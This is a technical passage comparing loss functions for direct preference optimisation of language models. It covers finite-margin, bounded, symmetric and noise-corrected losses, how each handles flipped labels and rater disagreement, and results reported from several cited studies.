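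The margin between a and c is always the sum of the other two margins, so the three cannot all equal 1. Training with the squared loss ends at margins of 2/3 for a over b, 2/3 for b over c and 4/3 for a over c. The hinge and the truncated quadratic do not penalise margins above 1, and training with either in small gradient steps from the reference model ends at margins of 1, 1 and 2. The table gives the resulting probability of response a.

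| Loss | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 35.6% | 56.3% | 99.9% |
| Hinge and truncated quadratic | 36.7% | 66.5% | 99.995% |
| Logistic and exponential, in the limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues ran the same bandit at β = 1 with all six of their losses and found the same division. The model ended up at *a* with the logistic loss, the exponential loss and the Savage loss, which is bounded and designed for data with outliers. It stayed closer to the reference model with the three finite-margin losses.

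A finite target therefore restores β's control over unanimous pairs, but it keeps the model close to its starting point only if β is large enough to make the target small. At β = 0.1, DPO's default, all of the losses put practically all of the probability on a, and nobody could tell them apart by sampling from the model.

In the bandit, the squared loss can also make response a less likely when another win for a is added to the data. Without the comparison of a with c, which the other two already imply, the squared loss can meet both remaining targets exactly, with margins of 1, 1 and 2, and a gets 66.5% at β = 1. Adding the third comparison lowers that to 56.3%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports this sensitivity in a similar three-response problem. It also reports a variant of DPO that has a finite target but changes little when the extra pair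 is added, because its loss rises less steeply away from the target.

IPO's derivation assumes pairs drawn independently from μ, which would include comparisons of a with c, but real preference data rarely satisfy this assumption.

### Pulling back pairs that are already in order

The same effect can arise between different prompts, because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. For example, one change to the model, such as answering the question more directly, might improve both an easy pair, now at m = 4, and a hard pair, now at m = 0.5. Under the squared loss, their weights are −6 and 1 respectively. If both pairs respond equally to the change, the update reverses it, even though the hard pair still needs more of it. The model already gets the easy pair right, but the loss treats that pair's excess margin as an error six times as large as the hard pair's shortfall.

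The hinge avoids this because it gives the easy pair no weight, but it has two weaknesses. First, it gives every pair below the threshold the same weight, so a pair at m = −4 counts no more than one at m = 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues saw the model degenerate when they removed DPO's weighting, although their unweighted version also lacked the hinge's stopping point. Second, once most pairs have passed the threshold, the update depends entirely on the few that remain. If 120 pairs in a batch of 128 are past m = 1, the other eight supply all of the gradient.

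The truncated quadratic equals the squared loss below the threshold and, like the hinge, is zero above it. In the example of the easy and hard pairs, the easy pair gets weight 0 and the hard pair gets weight 1, so the update still helps the hard pair. The weight falls gradually to zero as a pair approaches the threshold, whereas the hinge's weight drops suddenly from 1 to 0 there. In 2024, Tang and colleagues listed it as a loss that no preference-tuning method had yet used.

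Chen and colleagues compared five losses for classifiers: the hinge, squared, logistic, exponential and truncated quadratic, which they call the squared hinge. Only the truncated quadratic gives no weight to pairs beyond the threshold and also gives larger errors proportionally more weight.

The truncated quadratic still gives a badly misordered pair a large weight, with no upper limit. In the earlier batch of 127 pairs at m = 0 and one at m = −4, the pair at m = −4 holds 3.8% of the total weight, compared with 0.8% under the hinge and 1.5% under the logistic loss, so a wrong label on that pair does more damage.

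The truncated quadratic removes the pull-back, which is the only force that limits how large a margin grows. In the bandit, the other two pairs pushed the margin of a over c to 2. In a language model, updates for hard pairs can push the margins of easy ones far past the threshold, and the truncated quadratic does nothing to stop this. The pull-back is therefore also a reason to use the squared loss, even though it interferes with other pairs.

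Finally, all three losses use the same threshold, m = 1, for every pair. They push the margin toward 1 whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better than its rival, unless the data contain repeated or related comparisons that reveal the difference.

### A gate in place of a threshold

Pairwise Cringe switches a pair off gradually. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, multiply a training loss for the pair by a gate between 0 and 1:

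σ((b − M)/s), where M = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l).

The number b sets roughly where the gate closes, and s sets how gradually it closes. M involves no reference model, and the method has no KL penalty. The loss inside the gate combines the supervised loss on the preferred response with the Cringe loss on the rejected one. For each token of the rejected response, the Cringe loss samples an alternative from the model's top five predictions and raises the alternative's score relative to the rejected token's. Unlike a loss on whole responses, this controls where the probability taken from the rejected token goes.

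The gate shrinks like exp(−M/s) for large M but never reaches zero, so this part of the method still has an exponential tail. Xu and colleagues also tried a hard gate, which is 1 up to M = b and 0 beyond it, much like the gradient weight of the hinge.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark. A language model then compared the tuned model's answers to 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In a second iteration, the tuned model answered 20,000 new prompts four times each, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt as a new pair. Training then started again on the old and new pairs. The win rates are averages over three seeds.

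| Method | One iteration | Two iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cringe without a gate | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Cringe with a hard gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| Pairwise Cringe (soft gate) | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |

The paper's headline comparison is between two iterations of Pairwise Cringe, with a win rate of 54.7%, and one iteration of DPO, with 50.2%. When both methods get the same number of iterations, the lead is 1.8 points after one and 1.1 after two. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and repeating the training with other seeds doesn't remove the error from the choice of prompts, so the lead over DPO could easily be due to chance. Even a real lead would not show that the gate was responsible, since Pairwise Cringe also differs from DPO in its token-level loss and its lack of a reference model.

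Comparing the two gates is more informative because both use the same loss. The soft gate scored 4.2 and 4.8 points higher. In the first iteration, the hard gate's threshold was b = −10, so it could drop a pair while the rejected response was still thousands of times as probable as the preferred one. The soft gate also did better in the second iteration, when the threshold was b = 10. Xu and colleagues suggest that the soft gate helps because its own slope adds a second push on the margin. This is modest evidence against dropping pairs abruptly, since it comes from one model and one benchmark.

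On a narrower task, Pairwise Cringe and DPO both reduced GPT-2 Medium's repetition to near the human level. The supervised model had repeated about 15 three-word sequences per response, compared with 0.9 for people. Pairwise Cringe's text was slightly closer to the human responses than DPO's.

### A target taken from the reward

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, uses DPO's derivation to argue for a finite target. The best model for a reward r satisfies ρ = (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β. If the reward gap is finite, so is the correct value of ρ, and a loss that keeps pushing ρ up will overshoot it. Tan calls this a contradiction between DPO's derivation and its loss. The criticism applies to pairs with unanimous labels, but when raters disagree and the model learns their true split, the logistic loss already has a finite optimum.

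In principle, Tan's target would differ from pair to pair, with a larger ρ for a clearer preference. But preference data contain no rewards, so Tan absorbs the unknown gap into β. The target becomes ρ = 1/β for every pair, exactly as in IPO. What distinguishes the method is the shape of its curve and an added term:

−m · exp(−m) − s · exp(−s), where s = α · log(π₀(y_l)/π(y_l)).

The first part has its minimum at m = 1 and a gradient weight of (1 − m) · exp(−m). The weight is 273 at m = −4, 1 at m = 0 and −0.055 at m = 4. It therefore pulls well-ordered pairs back far more gently than the squared loss does, and the pull fades as the margin grows. Misordered pairs get an even larger weight than under the exponential loss. In the batch of 128, the one pair at m = −4 would account for 68% of the total weight.

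The second part applies the same curve to the rejected response alone and has its minimum where that response's log-probability has fallen by 1/α. If both parts reach their minimum, the preferred response's log-probability has changed by 1/β − 1/α. The loss thus sets a separate target for each response, which the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses on m cannot do. Whether the preferred response's log-probability rises or falls depends on α, whose value Tan does not report.

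Tan also claims that the new loss avoids exploding gradients. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, showed that if β is below 1, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Tan argues that the factor exp(−m) prevents this. However, DPO's weight also shrinks like exp(−m), so for large margins the slope of Tan's first term is about m − 1 times DPO's. The explosion is also less alarming than it sounds, because training changes parameters, which affect the loss through the log-probability, and the slope with respect to the log-probability shrinks to zero under both losses.

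Tan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The new loss beat DPO in 56.5% of comparisons with Qwen and 53.7% with Llama. Tan doesn't report the number of prompts or seeds, or how either method was tuned. If there were 500 prompts, a 95% interval would extend about 4.4 points either way, which would include a tie for Llama but not for Qwen. Tan also reports no runs with the squared loss, which has the same target, or without the added term, so even a real improvement could come from something other than the finite margin.

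## Losses for pairs that may be labelled wrongly

Some preference pairs are labelled wrongly. *RE-PO*, a paper on training with unreliable labels, attributes these errors to annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile raters. The standard noise model does not distinguish between these causes and assumes that each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, below one half.

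A flip swaps the preferred and rejected responses, which reverses the sign of the margin. If the model favours the better response by a margin of 4, a wrong label makes the recorded margin m = −4. Training on that pair then pushes the model towards the worse response, most strongly under the exponential loss. The exponential and logistic losses grow without limit as the margin falls, whereas a bounded loss levels off. Its slope therefore shrinks towards zero when the margin is very negative, and so does the pair's effect on training.

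Correct labels on similar pairs counteract a wrong one. Suppose five pairs are so alike that their true margins always move together, and one has a flipped label, as is typical at ε = 0.2. At a true margin of 4 under the logistic loss, the four correct labels push the margin up with a combined weight of 0.07, and the flipped one pushes it down with a weight of 0.98. The margin falls until these pushes balance at log 4, about 1.39. Under the exponential loss, they balance at half that margin. If the model instead memorises each pair separately, the correct labels no longer offset the flipped one, and both losses keep pushing that pair in the wrong direction.

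### Correcting the logistic loss

If ε is known, there are several ways to build it into the loss. Write f for the logistic loss. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − ε) · f(m) + ε · f(−m).

Since f(−m) = f(m) + m, the label-smoothed loss equals the logistic loss plus εm, and its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε. The weight is zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε) and negative at larger margins. For ε = 0.2, this target margin is log 4, or ρ = 13.9 when β = 0.1. Label smoothing is therefore a finite-margin loss. It pulls margins above the target back more gently than the squared loss does, because its weight never drops below −ε, which is −0.2 in this example.

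Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · f(m) − ε · f(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This debiased loss, which they call robust DPO (rDPO), is unbiased: averaged over random flips, it equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. To check this, let m be the true margin. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is the one above. With probability ε the label is wrong, and m and −m trade places. The average numerator is

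(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε) f(m) − ε f(−m)] + ε · [(1 − ε) f(−m) − ε f(m)] = (1 − 2ε) · f(m).

The correction requires the swap inside the second term. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) adapts the formula to another method but prints the same loss in both terms, which reduces the expression to the uncorrected loss.

The debiased loss has a gradient weight of σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this weight falls towards one third rather than zero as the margin m grows.

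A third option is to write down the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimise its negative logarithm:

−log[(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m)].

This noisy-likelihood loss never exceeds log(1/ε), and the label-smoothing loss is an upper bound on it. Chowdhury and colleagues chose not to use it because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. But *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves that minimising the noisy-likelihood loss achieves a near-optimal error rate when labels are flipped at random, so the debiased loss isn't needed to reach that rate.

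The table gives the gradient weights at ε = 0.2 and the true margin at which the five similar pairs settle.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 | Five similar pairs settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 1.39 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.75 |
| Debiased | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 | no limit |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.013 | no limit |

Label smoothing moves the margin further from the value it would have on clean labels. Flipped labels in the data already make ordinary DPO's margin settle at 1.39, and smoothing has the same effect as adding more flips. The debiased loss and the noisy likelihood both correct for the flips, so the margin grows without limit, as it does under DPO when labels are clean and unanimous.

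The ranking of the losses changes when the model memorises a pair. Label smoothing stops increasing the recorded margin at 1.39 even if the label is wrong, which limits the harm. The debiased loss pushes the model towards a wrong label harder than DPO does, and it keeps falling without limit as the recorded margin grows. If gradient descent acted directly on one margin with β = 1, the margin would pass 3,300 by time 10,000, compared with about 9 under the logistic loss. The debiased loss is unbiased only on average over many label flips, and a model that memorises individual labels doesn't average over them.

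For a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues also calculate that, because of the flips, the debiased loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the accuracy of DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

All three corrections need a value for ε, which can't be determined from the labels alone. If 68% of labels favour one response, perhaps 68% of raters prefer it, or perhaps 80% do and a fifth of the labels are flipped, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A correction that assumes the second case when the first is true treats disagreement among raters as labelling error.

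### Bounded and symmetric losses

Other losses resist flipped labels without needing the flip rate as an input. They include three bounded losses: the Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues tried in the bandit experiment, the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss.

| Loss | f(m) | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 | Five similar pairs settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(m))² | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 1.39 |
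| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 | no limit |
| Ramp | (1 − m)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier batch of 127 pairs at m = 0 and one at m = −4, the pair at m = −4 has 1.5% of the total weight under the logistic loss, but only 0.11% under the Savage loss and 0.06% under the sigmoid loss. Except for the noisy likelihood, the corrections based on ε do much less to screen out such a pair. The pair's share is 2.0% under label smoothing and 1.2% under the debiased loss.

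Bounding the loss doesn't by itself cancel the effect of flipped labels. At a true margin of 4 under the Savage loss, the flipped pair lowers the margin with a weight of 0.035, while the four correct pairs together raise it with a weight of only 0.0025. The margin falls back to 1.39, as it does under the logistic loss, because minimizing either loss makes the margin reflect the share of labels on each side.

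The property that does cancel uniform flips is symmetry. A loss is symmetric if f(m) + f(−m) equals the same constant K for every m. For a pair with true margin m, the average loss over random flips is then

(1 − ε) · f(m) + ε · f(−m) = (1 − ε) · f(m) + ε · [K − f(m)] = (1 − 2ε) · f(m) + εK.

A loss f is symmetric if f(m) + f(−m) equals the same constant K for every margin m. If each label is flipped with a fixed probability below one half, the average of a symmetric loss only shrinks by a constant factor and gains a constant, so whichever model minimises it on clean labels also minimises it on flipped ones. The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric with K = 1. The Savage loss is not symmetric, because f(m) + f(−m) is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.96 at m = 4.

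In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to labels that are flipped more often in one direction than the other. They argue that randomly swapping the order of the two responses evens out the two error rates. This works for a rater who favours whichever response comes first, but less well for their example of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. That rater errs only when GPT-4's answer is worse, so swapping the order doesn't change which pairs are mislabelled.

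Symmetric losses also discard information about how strongly the labels favour one response. The sigmoid loss pushes the margin up without limit whether 51% or 99% of labels favour that response. Nishimori and colleagues show that such losses can recover the order of the responses but not the size of the reward gap.

Another drawback of bounded losses is that none of them is convex. A convex curve that slopes down at m = 0 must slope down at least as steeply at every lower margin, so it rises without limit to the left. (The Savage loss is not convex, because it flattens out on the left, although Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses.) Because bounded losses flatten out in this way, a pair that the model gets badly wrong hardly affects training, whether or not its label is correct. Suppose that longer answers usually win in the data, but in one pair the shorter answer wins because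 the longer one contains a serious error. Once the model has learned to prefer length, this pair may have a margin of m = −4. It is correctly labelled and unusually informative, yet the sigmoid loss gives it a fourteenth of the weight it had at the start.

The only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, such as the unhinged loss 1 − m, which is unbounded and gives every pair the same weight. The debiased loss weights pairs almost equally when ε is large. At ε = 0.4 the weight always lies between 2 and 3, so pairs that the model ranks correctly get similar weight to pairs that it ranks wrongly.

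### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually test these losses by flipping a known share of the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the first 20 tokens of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They built 10,000 training pairs, leaving out those with nearly equal scores, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average sentiment score after 1,000 training steps.

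| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), clean labels | 0.99 |
| Debiased | 0.99 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0.90 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.82 |

The debiased loss made up the whole drop in score here, but the task suits it. The true reward is simple, thousands of pairs reflect the same preference, and the score rewards pushing the model strongly towards positive text without penalising distance from the reference model. Smoothing did help when the same corrections were used to fit a reward model for PPO, where the scores were 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing.

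The true error rate is unknown for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, so ε for the debiased loss was set by trying four values and keeping the best, 0.1. Label smoothing used the same value, although it had been chosen for the debiased loss. With Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement in win rate over the supervised model was 51% for the debiased loss, 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

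Nishimori and colleagues first trained a network to say which of two handwritten digits was larger, using 10,000 pairs. On the original labels, its accuracy was 90% with the logistic loss and 91% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 58% and 69%, respectively. The unhinged loss reached only 78% on the original labels, which suggests that weighting all pairs equally reduces accuracy even though the loss is symmetric.

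They then tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.1 throughout. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the model's answers with reference answers for 1,024 prompts.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Debiased | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
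| Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The debiased loss did no better than DPO, although it received the true flip rate. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points with no labels flipped and by 5.2 points with either 20% or 40% flipped, so more than half of its lead did not depend on the added flips. The lead without flips may arise because UltraFeedback already contains wrong labels, or because the sigmoid loss, whose initial weight is half that of the logistic loss, suits this β and step size better. On the Anthropic dialogues, its lead was smaller, at 1.3 points without flips and 2.5 points at 40%. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the sampled answers but not the training, so the reported significance tests do not account for variation between training runs.

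Sometimes the flips are deliberate and their rate is known exactly. In randomised response, a privacy technique, software flips each rater's label with a fixed probability so that no single label reveals that rater's view. Weng and colleagues compared three losses in this setting, using GPT-2 Large and a flip rate of 38%: the noisy likelihood, the debiased loss and a squared loss. Their squared loss is bounded because it measures the error in the predicted probability, whereas IPO's measures the error in the margin. On 1,442 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, the win rates against the supervised model were 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.6%, respectively. The losses also differed by no more than two points on a second, synthetic data set about financial decisions. These small differences agree with their theory, which gives all three losses the same error rate. But with 170 test prompts, a single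 run's win rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. They also report no run with an uncorrected loss, so the results don't show how much any of the corrections helped.

### Estimating the reliability of each pair

Using a single value of ε assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, although raters surely make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compares each pair's margin with those of the other pairs to estimate whether the pair is correctly labelled, flipped or a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises it accordingly.

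Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

A pair counts as in DPO when w = 1, has no influence when w = ½, and has its label reversed when w = 0. Giving every pair the same weight 1 − ε recovers the noisy likelihood. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A penalty on low weights keeps w at exactly 1 for every pair that the model ranks as labelled, or ranks the other way by only a small margin.

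A single label gives limited evidence about whether it is correct. Luo and colleagues prove that, when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, anyone judging whether it was flipped will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(|m|)), even if they know the true margin m. This minimum is 50% at a margin of 0, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires margins of around log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

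The method was tested by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two passes, with three seeds. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
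| Debiased | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weighting | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO, as it had in both earlier studies of flipped labels. This is consistent with the calculation that label smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk, although it might have done better with a different β. The debiased loss recovered part of the lost performance. Earlier, it had recovered all of the lost performance on film reviews but had not helped Llama-3.2-3B.

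Reliability weighting and PLC-DPO performed well at every flip rate, but probably not because they found the flipped pairs. In simulations with clear-cut flips, reliability weighting identified 95% of the flipped pairs and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct ones. On the language model, it identified about 30% and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of correct pairs. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though flipped pairs received no more of its correction than chance would give them. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage must come from something other than finding flipped pairs. They may benefit from limiting the growth of margins in general or from reducing the effect of errors already present in UltraFeedback.

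## What each loss makes the model learn

When raters disagree about a pair of responses, the shape of the loss curve determines which margin best fits their split. If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the data contain enough labels to show it, the best-fitting margin ranges from 0.6 to 1.39 across the losses compared so far. Some losses retain more information about the split than others.

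### The best margin for an 80–20 split

Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, m the margin of A over B, and w(m) the gradient weight. A label for A pushes m up with weight w(m), and a label for B, like a flipped label, pushes it down with weight w(−m). The average loss is lowest where the two pushes balance:

p · w(m) = (1 − p) · w(−m).

For the logistic loss, w(−m) is exp(m) times w(m), so the pushes balance when exp(m) = p/(1 − p). The Savage loss has the weight 2σ(m)σ(−m)², which gives the same ratio. For the exponential loss the ratio is exp(2m), which halves the best margin. At p = 0.8, the best margin is therefore 1.39 for the logistic and Savage losses and 0.69 for the exponential loss, as for the five similar pairs with one flipped label. For the squared loss, the pushes balance when 0.8 · (1 − m) = 0.2 · (1 + m), so the best margin is 0.6. The truncated quadratic has the same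 weights between −1 and 1, so it gives the same margin.

The hinge has weight 1 in both directions while m is between −1 and 1. The upward push is 0.8 and the downward push is 0.2, so the margin rises until it reaches 1, where the upward push stops.

| Loss | Best margin | 51% prefer A | 80% prefer A | 99% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.04 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
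| Exponential | ½ · log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.02 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | 1 for any majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss therefore keeps only the direction of the preference, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority give the same best margin. Under any of the other losses, the best margin determines p.

The language model's log-probabilities move by m/β, so a small β magnifies the differences between the losses. With β = 0.1 and an 80–20 split, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of about a million under the logistic loss, 22,000 under the hinge loss, 1,000 under the exponential loss and 400 under the squared loss.

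On Bradley–Terry data, the exponential loss at β has the same optimum as the logistic loss at 2β. No choice of β gives the squared loss that optimum. As agreement rises from 80% to 99%, the optimal margin more than triples under the logistic loss but grows by only 63% under the squared loss.

### Right order and right probability

Statisticians call a loss calibrated if minimising its average puts the margin on the side of the majority. A convex loss f is calibrated if it slopes down at zero. The slope of the average loss at m = 0 is (2p − 1) · f′(0), so the average loss then falls in the majority's direction, and convexity keeps the minimum on that side. Tang and colleagues impose this condition to get training started, and all the convex losses in the table meet it. The Savage loss is not convex, but it is also calibrated because the margin that minimises its average loss is the log-odds.

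A real model never reaches the exact minimum, so it also matters how many pairs a nearly optimal model gets wrong. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a standard bound to DPO. They measure accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the model has raised the preferred response relative to the other, and show that

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 · excess loss),

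where the excess is the distance of the average logistic loss from its lowest possible value. An excess of 0.01 can cost at most 14 percentage points of accuracy, and an excess of 0.0001 at most 1.4. The bound holds because the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true and the predicted answer. A small divergence keeps the predicted probability close to p, and the model can only get the order wrong if its prediction falls on the wrong side of one half.

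Properness is a stronger property. A loss on stated probabilities is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Applying this to a loss on margins requires a link, a function that turns a margin into a probability. The right link is σ(m) for the logistic and Savage losses, σ(2m) for the exponential loss, and (1 + m)/2 for the squared loss. Under the exponential loss, an 80% preference produces a margin of 0.69, which the wrong link, σ(m), would turn into 67%. The hinge loss has no suitable link because preferences of 51% and 99% produce the same margin.

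### One score for each response

Calibration and properness assume the model can set each pair's margin independently. But DPO gives each response a single score, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, as in the three-response bandit.

In Bradley–Terry data, log-odds add up. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, then a beats c 94.1% of the time, and the log-odds are 1.39, 1.39 and 2.77 after rounding. The logistic loss can fit all three. The exponential loss can too, because it fits half the log-odds, which also add up. The squared loss would need 0.6, 0.6 and 0.88, which do not add up, so it cannot fit all three exactly.

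The squared loss has to compromise, and how it does so depends on how often each response appears in the data. As its derivation showed, it fits each response's average win rate g against the sampled responses, which gives the margin m = 2 · [g(y) − g(y′)]. If c makes up 10% of the samples and a and b share the rest equally, the margin of a over b is 0.57. It is 0.49 if all three are equally common and 0.35 if c makes up 80%. The raters' opinion of a and b is the same in all three cases, and the logistic loss gives a margin of 1.39 in each.

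The model learns the order of the responses more reliably than the size of the margins between them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the squared loss ranks responses correctly under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if a is usually preferred to b, and b to c, then a is preferred to c at least as often as a is preferred to b, and at least as often as b is preferred to c. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition.

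When a response beats every other response more than half the time, the squared loss may still not rank it first. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 95% of the time, and a beats c 55% of the time. If all three are sampled equally and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, a's average win rate is 55% and b's is 62%, because b beats c so often. The squared loss therefore ranks b first. It ranks a first only if c makes up less than 20% of the samples. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that for every fixed sampling distribution, there are some preferences for which the squared loss fails to rank first the response that beats all others.

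The logistic loss has the same problem here. At its minimum, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the response's score. The loss therefore also ranks responses by average win rate, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. With equal sampling, the fitted margins of a over b are as follows.

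| Loss | Margin of a over b |
|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.29 |
| Exponential | −0.19 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | −0.13 |
| Hinge | 0 |

None of these losses puts *a* ahead, although some scores would order all three pairs correctly. Calibration guarantees the right order only when each margin can be set independently, which is not the case here.

### Preferences that no score can represent

When raters' preferences form a cycle, no set of scores orders every pair correctly. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 80% of the time. If each pair is sampled equally often, the logistic, exponential and squared losses all give the three responses the same score. Ranking them a, b, c would be better, because it would agree with raters in 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% for a tie.

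Wills and colleagues bound the logistic loss that such preferences make unavoidable. For any three responses, they add the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a. The sum, which they call the curl, is zero for every triple exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let I be the average squared curl over triples drawn at random. For a model that can represent any scores, the smallest achievable excess loss is at most I/24. If all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, it is at least δ²I/6.

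In the 80% cycle, the curl is 3 · log 4, or 4.16. Only two in nine random triples contain all three responses, because draws can repeat, so I is two-ninths of the squared curl, or 3.84. The unavoidable excess is exactly 0.128, within the bounds of 0.026 and 0.160. A larger model can't reduce it, because it would still give each response a single score.

The bound covers only the logistic loss and excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. Losses with exponential tails and losses with finite margins differ most on these preferences.

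It is uncertain how often cycles occur in real data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* built preferences from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each response on several qualities, and found 118 prompts with cycles and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences. But it chose a quality at random for each pair, so a cycle could arise just because it compared a with b on helpfulness and b with c on brevity.

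Preference cycles do more harm when developers train repeatedly on a model's own responses. The same paper studies repeated rounds of the squared loss on a three-way cycle, drawing some of each round's samples from the current model. Whichever response the model favours becomes common in the samples, and the response that beats it then gains probability. When each response is preferred to the next 80% of the time, β = 0.1 and the reference model is fixed, the equal split becomes unstable once more than 29% of the samples come from the current model, and the probabilities keep oscillating around it. They settle if β is raised to 1.

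### Which curves fit DPO's derivation

Tang and colleagues proved that the equivalence with RLHF still holds when the loss curve changes, but they did not establish which curves suit which model of how raters choose. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this question with a much more general theory in *DPO Unchained*. They assume that raters choose y over y′ with probability F(u(y) − u(y′)), where u is a utility and F is any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. They also let raters decline to choose, so the probabilities for the two responses may sum to less than 1.

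Their main theorem is that any strictly decreasing loss curve can be combined with any such F, because some strictly proper loss always connects them. The curve need not be convex, so the Savage and sigmoid losses qualify. The squared loss does not qualify, because it increases for m > 1. A strict reading of the condition also excludes the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, which are flat there.

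A decreasing curve doesn't always recover the raters' probabilities when it is used for both outcomes. The theorem builds a proper loss by using the chosen curve for one outcome and constructing a matching curve for the other. For the exponential loss and the Bradley–Terry model, the resulting loss is exp(m) when B wins and −m when A wins, and its minimum is at the full log-odds. Preference tuning instead uses exp(m) when B wins and exp(−m) when A wins, so the model still learns half the log-odds.

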